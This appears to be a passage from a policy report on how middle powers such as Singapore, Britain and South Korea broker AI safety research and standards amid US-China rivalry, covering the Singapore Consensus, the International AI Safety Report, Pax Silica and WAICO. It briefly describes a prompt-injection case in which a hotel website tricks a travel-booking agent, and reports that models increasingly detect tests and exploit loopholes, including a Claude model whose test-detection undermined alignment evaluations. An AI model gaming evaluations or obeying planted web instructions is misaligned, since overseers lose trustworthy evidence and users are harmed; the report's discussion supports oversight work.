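No Chinese institute belongs to the Network, but Chinese researchers have worked with Americans on two international documents about AI safety. Singapore's government convened the experts who wrote the first, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The British government commissioned the second, the International AI Safety Report, and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Neither document is binding on governments or companies.

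### How the Singapore Consensus came about

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss which problems in AI safety most need research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) describes how they arrived at a common text. A committee of eight prepared a draft before the meeting. Three members worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and one in Singapore. The committee took proposals from the first International AI Safety Report and from research agendas by NIST, OpenAI, the British AI safety institute and others.

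All participants received the draft, and the organizers revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion. The organizers do not mention a vote. Contributors gave their own views, not their employers'. Two of the five writing coordinators came from Singapore's IMDA, so the country helped write the text as well as host the meeting.

The American contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and researchers from universities such as Stanford and MIT. The Chinese contributors included researchers and staff from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The list includes no US federal agency or large Chinese AI company.

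Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. This time they included Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) again lists no US federal agency among its contributors. The Chinese participants now have closer ties to their government than the American participants have to theirs.

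### What the experts agreed to study

The 2025 text divides the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measure how likely and how severe a harm is. This includes audits, forecasts, secure facilities for outside testers, and ways to make measurements precise and repeatable.
- **Development:** specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result.
- **Control:** monitor systems after release, intervene when something goes wrong, and help society adapt.

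A risk assessment of an AI agent that books business travel might measure how often a dishonest hotel website can trick the agent into buying the wrong room. Developers could then train the agent to ignore instructions on websites, and a separate monitor could hold back unusual payments.

The 2026 edition added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had become more common despite efforts to prevent them.

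Song and colleagues also look for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing what they know. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. Their first example of such an area is risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act, such as by adding safeguards. The experts agreed that thresholds would be useful but did not set any.

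The 2026 Consensus (Bengio et al.) acknowledges that its contributors also disagree about how to prioritize the research. This makes it less useful to a government that can afford only some of the research.

### Can safety research leave out policy?

Both editions cover technical research and exclude research on AI policy, which probably made agreement easier. A Chinese professor and an American engineer can both support better monitoring of AI agents without discussing which authority should see the results.

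In *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, Celine Yang argues that the separation does not really work, because "safety" and "risk" define the aims of technical research, and culture and politics influence what people mean by both words. One of her examples is the Chinese rule about "core socialist values". A filter that users cannot get around could block instructions for making a nerve agent in one country and criticism of the ruling party in another. Engineers can measure how well the filter works in both cases, but they cannot call it a safety measure without deciding what it ought to block.

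The shared research still has value despite her objection, since a filter that fails to block what its owner intended is defective under any government. Her objection is stronger when applied to the choice of subjects. The 2026 edition sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety and loss of control. None of the seven is about discrimination or political content, which concern European and Chinese regulators respectively. The experts may have agreed partly because they gave little space to the subjects on which their governments differ.

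### Rules for AI agents, side by side

The 2026 Consensus comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles and cites rules or guidance from several governments under each. These are four of the ten:

| Principle | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an agent only the access it needs | NIST suggests different levels of trust for different settings | The industry ministry tells users not to give agents administrator rights | None cited |
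| Make each agent identifiable | A federal cybersecurity centre wants ways to identify and authenticate agents | The internet regulator wants a central register of agents | The AI Act requires transparency for high-risk systems |
| Test before release | NIST advises setting minimum performance and risk limits for the release decision | TC260 bases safety classes on use, intelligence and scale | The AI Act regulates real-world tests of high-risk systems |
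| Make sure people can stop the agent | None cited | TC260 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" | The AI Act requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems |

This comparison covers all three camps, whereas IMDA's published crosswalks for AI Verify cover only American guidance. The comparison could help a middle power find a subject for a new standard. Stopping an agent looks like a promising subject for China and the EU, and according to the comparison, Singapore recommends putting the stop mechanism where the agent cannot tamper with it.

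However, as with the crosswalks, two rules in the same row may require different things. For example, a company could give its agents secure digital identities, as the American centre wants, without entering them in a central register. The paper describes its findings as exploratory.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to write it. The UK government (2025) has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home.

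The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lays down this procedure for the first report:

1. Each participating government nominates one person to an expert advisory panel.
2. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
3. The panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts.
4. The chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair decides.
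5. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments have nominated both academics and government staff to the panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. According to the report's panel list, China's nominee in July 2025 was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Singapore's was an official from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and the United States' was a lawyer from the Commerce Department.

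According to the UK government, the report's principles draw on practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a delegation can hold up a sentence it dislikes. In Bengio's report, a government can only comment, and its nominee can ask for a footnote. This protects the writers, but a government that had no power over the text can more easily ignore it later.

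The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where appropriate. Their account of the process does not mention footnotes for dissent, so it is unclear whether the 2024 rule still applied. The report makes no policy recommendations.

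They also narrowed the subject to risks from the most capable systems, whereas the previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They say they narrowed it because frontier risks are highly uncertain and because they wanted to complement other work, including that of a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The change brought the report closer to American priorities, but it did not keep the US government involved.

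### Whether the United States endorsed the 2026 edition

News reports in February 2026 said that the United States had declined to back the new edition, and the published panel lists support this. The July 2025 list has 30 countries, including the United States, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still counted 30 in November. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, which are all those on the July list except the United States.

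Bengio confirmed to the press that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. It may have objected to the content, or it may have wanted to be less involved in international agreements in general.

It is misleading to say that the other governments "endorsed" or "signed" the report. The 2024 procedure has no signing step, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. China's name on the list means that Beijing nominated an expert and does not imply that it accepted the findings.

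Americans still did much of the work, though their government did not take part in the report. The writers included researchers from Stanford, MIT and Harvard, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, was also one of the writers, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers. The Chinese government had a nominee, but none of the 18 industry reviewers was a Chinese company.

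The Chinese state newspaper China Daily noted approvingly that the 2026 edition highlights TC260's safety framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. The report thus introduced Chinese safety policy to readers in other countries, although describing a framework falls far short of adopting it.

The British government published the report with a minister's foreword even though the United States had dropped out and China had stayed in. This is modest evidence of British independence from the United States, and it contrasts with Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The evidence would be stronger if the United States were known to have asked Britain to stop.

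### From better evaluations to a standard

Both groups of experts want better ways to test AI models. In 2025, Song and colleagues asked for test protocols that different organizations could standardize. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release had become harder because models more often recognize a test and exploit loopholes in it. The same ideas appear in three later projects, but there is only weak evidence that the projects took them from the scientific documents.

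Singapore's IMDA helped produce the Consensus and also sponsors the testing standard ISO/IEC 42119-8. Voting on the proposal for that standard closed on 10 June 2025 after at least eight weeks, so it must have opened by mid-April, before the experts met in Singapore. The meeting therefore cannot have produced the proposal, but it could still influence the unfinished text.

**The European Code of Practice.** The Code came out in July 2025, six months after the first International AI Safety Report, and some people worked on both. The 2026 Consensus cites part of the Code and lists Bengio and Daniel Privitera, an adviser on the safety report, among its authors. However, they could have taken the Code's requirement of repeatable evaluations from the wider research literature rather than from the report.

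In July 2026 the Network advised testers to report any sign that a model had detected a test. The British AI Security Institute, which coordinates the Network, also helps staff the safety report's secretariat, so it certainly knew of the finding, which was well known in the field. Apollo Research, a testing organization, had already concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not give reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often showed signs of detecting the test.

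All three cases have a documented connection between people or institutions, but the transfer of any particular clause is only a supposition. Showing more would require a citation in the final text, or a comment from a national body that referred to one of the documents.

There is better evidence of influence in the other direction, from SC 42 to the scientists. The companion report on AI agents adapts its three stages, from design to operation, partly from two SC 42 standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 22989.

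### Why scientists agree more easily than delegations

Scientists who sign up to a research agenda lose little if they are wrong, and they can accept a colleague's topic without giving up their own. Members of a national delegation have to consider what a clause will cost their companies and whether a regulator might later make it compulsory. The rules also differ, since one person settles disagreements in the International AI Safety Report, while a minority of national bodies can defeat a draft International Standard.

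The scientific groups are also small and overlap. Bengio, Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had roles in both documents, and two of the writing coordinators for the 2025 Consensus, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the 2026 safety report, so the second document is not independent proof that Chinese and American scientists agree. Researchers who doubt the importance of these risks may have had less interest in taking part, whereas SC 42 must work with any company or official that a national body sends.

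The contrast was visible in the summer of 2026. Singapore published its second Consensus in July. In roughly the same weeks, the G7 leaders met in France and all 193 UN member states were invited to talks in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers that summer's meetings.

Risk thresholds are an example of what scientists can agree on but delegations may leave out. The Consensus treats them as a common interest, and its 2026 edition calls for agreed thresholds in every policy area. Yet neither Singapore's proposed testing standard nor the Network's list of agreed points sets one. A threshold can keep a product off the market, so companies and governments have much more reason to dispute a specific number than the general need for thresholds.

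Some of the scientists' caution may also disappear. The experts can write that current tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, but an auditor needs a requirement that a company either meets or does not. A customer who sees the certificate may never learn how much the test could have missed.

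## Pax Silica, WAICO and the pressure to choose

American and Chinese scientists could work on the same research agenda because it did not commit their governments to anything. Governments face a harder choice over two new coalitions. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, and seven months later China led the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica but not WAICO, and Canada has joined neither. Neither coalition publishes formal standards, but either could influence what its members propose or avoid in the bodies that do.

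### Two founding texts

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, they want to reduce "coercive dependencies", which means reliance on suppliers that could cut them off to put pressure on them. The coalition covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories, data centres and logistics.

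WAICO has a more formal basis. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered there. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Governments accept the agreement through their own legal procedures. China's legislature ratified it in November, according to a foreign ministry briefing cited in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026).

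WAICO's members are still deciding how to structure the organization. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Non-binding declaration, December 2025 | Intergovernmental agreement, July 2026 |
| Main purpose | Secure supply chains for AI | Cooperation on AI development and governance, with help for developing countries |
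| Size in late 2026 | 24 to 26 signatories, depending on the count | 38 signatories |
| Members among the five countries | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, South Korea | None |
| Technical standards | Not mentioned in its November 2026 declaration | A stated area of coordination |
| Attitude to double membership | The State Department objects | China has invited the EU and the United States to join |

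Counts of Pax Silica's signatories vary by source. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American think tank, lists 25 by August. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* gives 24 in September. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. The difference probably comes from how each source treats the European Union and Taiwan.

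WAICO has grown faster. Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Jakarta Post put the membership at 37 in its report on a panel discussion in Jakarta, and the Russian site Klerk.ru reported 38 signatories in late November in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, as Milev (2026) notes in *Waico and China's AI diplomacy*.

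Canada attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but did not sign. Bean lists Canada's exclusion among the criticisms of the coalition.

More surprisingly, the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU on 25 June 2026, citing AI and supply-chain security (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Pax Silica therefore includes two of the three camps. In theory, its members could agree on a test method that both Washington and Brussels accept. But the United States convenes the coalition, so a middle power would have to show that it had done more than support an American proposal.

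### Where standards come in

The Straits Times reports that WAICO aims to coordinate national AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. That coordination could mean no more than training courses for officials. It could also mean that members agree to use the same Chinese test when their governments buy AI systems, or that they vote together in ISO and IEC.

Countries that voted together could defeat a draft International Standard. A draft fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative, and national bodies outside SC 42 may vote too. Even if all 49 P-members supported a draft, 17 other countries could defeat it by voting against it with written reasons, because 17 of 66 votes is just over a quarter. They could do this without ever having sent an expert to the committee. WAICO is large enough to make this conceivable, though some of its members already sit on SC 42, others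 may lack full voting rights, and nobody has reported any attempt to organize a vote. The tactic would not work against a Technical Specification, because only P-members vote on it.

Pax Silica's members have said less about standards but more about regulation. At their second summit, in June 2026, the United States presented a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries signed. The signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). An American delegate could quote the Statement against a signatory that wanted "shall" in a safety clause. The signatory could answer that voluntary standards are not regulation, and the non-binding text would not settle the argument.

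On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They included the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, but not the EU. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it in full, and the word "standards" does not appear. The signatories plan five working groups, on these subjects:

- "pro-innovation" policy frameworks;
- the adoption of AI in key sectors;
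- supply chain cooperation;
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The policy and security groups could each end up discussing how to test models. The declaration's definition of "sensitive technologies" may affect standards work sooner. It includes software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Most testing methods fall outside this definition, but a red-teaming procedure that reliably draws out a model's skill at cyberattacks could qualify. SC 42's Korean-led project on red teaming is open to Chinese experts, so a cautious official in Seoul or Singapore might keep the most useful part of such a procedure out of a draft, even if no American had asked.

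The signatories could not fully agree on vocabulary. The text uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", with a footnote saying that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

### The draft letter and the lobbying of ASEAN

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts a mid-August 2026 Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the draft, officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment, and that a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated. Reuters could not determine whether or when the department would send it, and the department declined to comment.

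Whatever happened to the letter, the department later took much the same position in public. It said that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*. Judging by this statement, Pax Silica is a bloc, because its leading power expects loyalty.

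The department has not explained what counts as substantive engagement. Full membership of WAICO presumably counts, but it is less clear whether the rule would cover a government that sent an observer to a summit in Shanghai or compared its testing framework with a Chinese standard.

China has also applied pressure. The South China Morning Post reported in August that Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN states heavily before WAICO's founding and offered them "exclusive privileges" to back it. The Straits Times, which relays the report, does not specify the privileges. Seven ASEAN members have joined WAICO, while only Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica. Lobbying may have contributed, but Chinese finance and cheap open models would have attracted some of these governments anyway.

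Beijing publicly presents WAICO as open to everyone. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* cites a Brussels news outlet whose unnamed sources said that China invited the European Commission to join in October. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States the following month. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that the two powers use different messages because China still has to win over third countries, while the United States already has a network of allies. If that explains China's openness, Beijing might become more demanding once WAICO is well established.

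### Singapore between the two

Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. It told critics in January 2026 that it works with international partners where both sides benefit, and that the coalition offered opportunities in manufacturing and AI infrastructure. It then received an invitation to join WAICO. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, told Parliament on 9 September that the government was considering it. She said that ASEAN had no common position on either coalition, and that comparing the two one-to-one was less useful than looking at Singapore's overall relationship with each partner.

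The government had announced no decision by late November, but several other things happened that month:

- **15 November:** Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.
- **16 November:** the US Commerce Department issued new controls on advanced AI chips that covered Singapore.
- **18 November:** IMDA officials met China's internet regulator in Beijing.
- **21 November:** Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Premier Li Qiang, and the two governments announced a joint mapping of AI frameworks.
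- **26 November:** news reports said Nvidia had halted server shipments to Singapore and three of its neighbours.

Under the American controls, a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a US licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, which had been renting it abroad because they could not import advanced chips. Exporters also need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Commerce Department says these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Jakarta Post's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after US curbs* (2026). For more than two years, companies in Singapore had been able to buy the chips without a licence.

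The dispute centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating the company over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and that Washington has put it on a trade blacklist. The Singaporean government replied that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and asked Washington for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Its home affairs ministry also complained that American investigators had done little to help its inquiries despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

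On 27 November, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said he could not confirm the reports about Nvidia. The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026) also quotes analysts at Fitch, a credit-rating agency, who expect Southeast Asian governments to find it harder to keep American technology while attracting Chinese investment.

Suspected smuggling explains the controls better than a wish to punish countries for considering WAICO. The controls cover Indonesia and Malaysia, which belong to WAICO, but also Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, and Thailand, which is in neither. No American official is known to have connected chip licences with standards or with WAICO. Signing the San Francisco Declaration did not earn Singapore an exemption, since the controls came one day later.

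The licences could still become a means of pressure. Before November, Washington would have needed a new rule to restrict Singapore's chip supply, but now an official only has to delay an application. If Singapore declined the WAICO invitation and then got licences more easily than Malaysia, outsiders would suspect a bargain, though better policing of smugglers in Singapore could also explain the easier licensing.

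### A Chinese mapping for AI Verify

As a result of the meeting with Li Qiang, IMDA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have mapped AI Verify against a Chinese industry standard for managing AI system risks, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils green shipping, AI governance initiatives with China* (2026). The academy, a state research institute, also took part in the second Singapore Consensus. Singapore had already mapped AI Verify to the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to other international standards, according to The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*.

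A Singaporean company that sells scheduling software to hospitals in Boston and Shanghai could use the same AI Verify records to answer some of both customers' questions. IMDA says the mapping could help businesses avoid repeating some checks.

As with NIST and European law, a shared link to AI Verify does not connect the American and Chinese documents to each other. If the American table matched an AI Verify process with an action on cyberattacks and the Chinese table matched the same process with a clause on illegal content, records of cyberattack tests alone would not help the customer in Shanghai. Singapore could find out how often this happens by publishing all three documents side by side and marking the rows where they require the same work. This combined table would be more useful to a broker than either table alone.

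The mapping is also weak evidence of acceptance. A state research institute helped compare the documents, but no Chinese regulator or American agency has promised to accept AI Verify records as proof.

The mapping is stronger evidence of independence. Singapore announced it five days after the new chip controls, when the country badly needed Washington's goodwill. Three days before the announcement, IMDA and the Chinese regulator discussed governance standards and AI safety and agreed to deepen their cooperation, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang meets PM Wong, DPM Gan in S’pore* (2026) mentions a further meeting on 22 November about helping businesses deal with both countries' rules. However, officials must have started the mapping well before the controls, and Washington is not known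 to have asked them to stop, so they may just have finished work that nobody opposed.

Wong told reporters at the end of his visit that Singapore wanted to stay open to American, Chinese and other technologies. He accepted that some separation might be unavoidable in sensitive, high-end areas, according to The Straits Times. Neither that report nor The Business Times' account of the meeting with Li mentions WAICO. A mapping may suit Singapore better than WAICO membership, because it brings Chinese content into Singapore's work without Singapore having to join an organization that the State Department opposes.

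### The technology agreements of 2025

The United States also has direct technology agreements with three of the five countries: the United Kingdom, signed in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea, signed that October. All three agreements are non-binding. Each has a similar clause under which the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the partner's AI institute are to work towards best practice in measurement and standards for AI models.

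The clause could gradually affect what the partners propose in SC 42, although it does not commit anyone to vote with the United States there or to reject a Chinese method. If British and American testers develop a procedure together, the British experts will know it well and will probably suggest it when SC 42 needs one. The procedure might be a good test, but it would reach the committee with the support of two national bodies before a Chinese expert had seen it.

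The agreements also promote "pro-innovation" AI policy, a phrase the San Francisco signatories also chose for their first working group. A partner that wanted stricter safety requirements would have to argue that those requirements help innovation, for instance because hospitals buy more AI systems when they can trust the test results.

In December 2025, within three months of the British agreement, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended it over trade disputes, including ones about food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. Britain had signed the Pax Silica Declaration only days before. Even if work under the agreement has since resumed, the suspension shows that unrelated trade disputes can interrupt a partnership on AI standards. The two institutes continued to cooperate through the Network, which published its testing guidance in July 2026, so this technical work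 evidently did not depend on the agreement.

Washington negotiated the Japanese and Korean agreements alongside trade deals as well, and could use them in the same way.

### When a model disappears

Dependence on American models can affect standards more quickly than dependence on chips. A data centre can keep using its existing chips while it waits for a licence, but a company that uses a model over the internet can lose access overnight. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls.

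The directive had nothing to do with standards, but a similar one could disrupt them in several ways. For example, a bank in Singapore might test its chatbot by the method in ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned standard for text systems, and show the results to its customers. If the developer then suspended the model behind the chatbot, the bank would switch to another to keep the service running. The old results would no longer describe the chatbot, and the bank would have to repeat the tests while customers waited.

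Similarly, a safety institute halfway through evaluating a suspended model could not finish. It might also be unable to repeat an earlier test of a different system if it had used the suspended model as the judge. Judge models make different errors, so scores from a replacement would be hard to compare with the old ones.

Drafters can reduce these risks by requiring testers to record which version of a judge model they used and to keep the full answers, so that people or another model could grade them again. They could also recommend judge models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw a copy that a laboratory already holds. But several of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and an American or European customer might not trust a safety score from one of them.

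The effect on negotiations is more speculative. The British institute already depended on American developers for access to their models, and the June directive showed that the US government can end that access too. British officials might therefore avoid a fight over a clause Washington disliked. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told The Korea Times that access to advanced AI for countries like Britain and Germany depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing. According to Brookings, Washington might respond to a joint project by middle powers by, for example, putting conditions on chip licences or applying pressure through security relationships. These are reasons for delegations to be cautious, but there is no known record of one changing its vote because of them.

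### Can a state separate chips from norms?

A government could try to keep its chip supply separate from its work on safety standards. It would buy American chips and obey American export rules, but decide for itself what safety standards it wants and whom to write them with.

Kazakhstan seems to show that a country can join both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he attended the ceremony in Shanghai that made his country a founding member of WAICO. Kazakhstan has an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to 10 billion dollars, for a "data center valley". It also received a record 2.8 billion dollars of Chinese direct investment in 2025, according to local officials. It hopes WAICO will give it a voice in setting regional and global AI standards. The Korea Times reports no penalty from either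 side.

Kazakhstan's membership in both coalitions is limited evidence that middle powers can avoid choosing between them. It joined both before the State Department objected in public, so it did not defy a warning, and it has minerals and cheap electricity that both powers want. To show independence on norms, Kazakhstan would still have to support a safety text that one of the powers opposed and keep its place in both coalitions. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the newspaper that her country was hedging like everyone else and was in a "very precarious spot".

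Signing the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains evidently does not prevent a government from having its own AI rules or from sharing them with Europe. European standards bodies adopted the British security code on 8 December 2025, and Britain signed the declaration in Washington four days later. The AI Basic Act of South Korea, another member, came into force the following month with its safety duties for very large models intact. The EU joined without giving up its AI Act.

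Sharing them with China is different, because Pax Silica's members want to depend less on China. Yet Washington cannot easily object to all contact, since it has its own AI dialogue with Beijing, which the two governments announced in September, and American experts work alongside Chinese ones in SC 42. Washington also has a reason for restraint because American companies need machines, materials and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings advises these countries not to use this dependence as a threat, because a confrontation would probably hurt them too.

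The separation is easiest to maintain when the subject is technical and the work is done in an existing body. A Korean editor who accepts a Chinese comment on red teaming is doing what the ISO and IEC rules require. If Korea wrote the same clause with China inside WAICO, it would be supporting a rival organization.

The American position may eventually affect work that does not involve China. Brookings points out that the draft letter never names China, and that "duplicative" could describe any independent project by middle powers. US officials might apply the word to the five-country pact to prepare joint drafts for SC 42 if they disliked one of the drafts. The pact's members could reply that the drafts go to a committee with an American chair and secretariat, where ANSI can comment on every line.

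Singapore's answer to China's invitation will be a more direct test. If it joins WAICO, the State Department will have to decide whether to enforce its position against a founding member of Pax Silica. If it declines, its later work with the Chinese academy will matter more than the refusal. Singapore and the academy could extend their mapping into a shared test method, or let it lapse while Singaporean companies wait for chip licences.

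## The cases compared: when brokerage works and when it fails

On the public record, no case passes all four tests for a broker. Two camps accepted the G7 code that Japan brought about, but nobody can trace any of its clauses to Japan. The British security code kept its British wording, but only Europe has adopted it. In the table, "not known" means the votes, comments or drafts that would answer the question are closed to outsiders. "Not tested" means no camp is known to have put pressure on the country over this work.

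| Case | Access | Content | Acceptance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Yes: all three camps can join the SC 42 project | Started the project; later changes not known | Not yet: the specification is unfinished | Some: mapped AI Verify to a Chinese standard days after US chip controls |
| United Kingdom: AI security code | Partly: Americans co-wrote an earlier text and Europeans voted; Chinese role not known | Yes: 72 provisions, almost unchanged | One camp: Europe | Not tested |
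| Japan: Hiroshima code | Partly: United States and EU, without China | Chaired the talks; authorship of clauses not known | Yes: United States and EU, in 2023 | Not tested |
| South Korea: AI testing series | Yes: all three camps can comment and vote | Yes: a Korean proposed and co-edited Part 2 | Part 2 published; the camps' votes not known | Not tested, but chip trade exposes it to both powers |
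| Canada: ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes: all three camps belong to SC 42 | Proposed the project; Canadian clauses not known | Companies in all camps can use it; Canadian mediation not known | Not tested |
| The Network | Partly: United States and EU, without China | Partly: middle powers led tests, but the guidance rests mainly on a NIST draft | Partly: shared guidance, no duty to accept results | Not tested |
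| Singapore Consensus and International AI Safety Report | Yes, for experts; governments only in part | Yes: Singapore helped write one, Britain commissioned the other | Experts agreed; no government committed itself | Some: Britain published after the US government withdrew |
| Pax Silica and WAICO | Divided: United States and EU in one, China in the other | No safety standard so far | None | Under pressure: Washington objects to competing commitments |

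### What the stronger cases have in common

The countries that clearly affected a text either brought a draft or supplied an editor. Britain gave ETSI a finished code, and a South Korean researcher proposed and edited a specification. The meetings in Seoul and Singapore have had no comparable visible effect. Contacts made there may take years to lead to a clause, so it is too early to conclude that hosting doesn't work.

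Smaller groups worked faster. The G7 agreed its code in about five months, and the British code became a European Standard in about ten months. The Korean specification took about five years in SC 42, where all three camps can vote. The Korean editors also had to adapt an older series of software standards, so membership does not explain the whole difference. But a government that wants a result before its next election has a reason to choose a forum without China.

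In all the cases, the parties agreed on methods and vocabulary but not on how to judge results. Suppose an American and a European tester follow the Network's guidance and both find that a model solves 40 of 100 hacking problems. They have good reason to trust each other's number, but the guidance does not set a threshold for how many is too many, and neither government has to accept the other's report.

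The evidence on independence is the thinnest. Singapore and Britain each did something Washington might have disliked, but no American official is known to have asked them to stop, perhaps because voluntary documents rarely matter enough to dispute. The middle powers' record therefore comes almost entirely from low-stakes work, and it gives little basis for predicting what they would do if a clause could keep an American or Chinese model off the market.

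### Tran's theory of influence through certification

Tran's theory of why middle powers might have any influence begins with the opacity of AI models. Even someone with full access to a large model may be unable to tell why it gave a certain answer. Software can produce an explanation afterwards, but different methods sometimes give contradictory explanations of the same answer. Tran gives the example of models that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the picture.

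Companies and governments also have reasons to keep models closed, such as trade secrets and national security. Regulators therefore check the process around the model. Tran compares this to drug approval, where regulators can rely on clinical trials without knowing exactly how each drug works. Authority then passes to whoever runs the tests and audits and issues the certificates. Since the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's systems or promises, a capable state with ties to both can certify for them and translate between their rules.

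Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes three strategies:

- Delay and hedging: the state postpones costly choices, as South Korea did when waivers for chip equipment bought its companies time.
- Selective alignment: the state works with different partners on separate tasks without taking anyone's side in general. Singapore can do this, Tran argues, because data rules and software are easier to recombine than chip factories.
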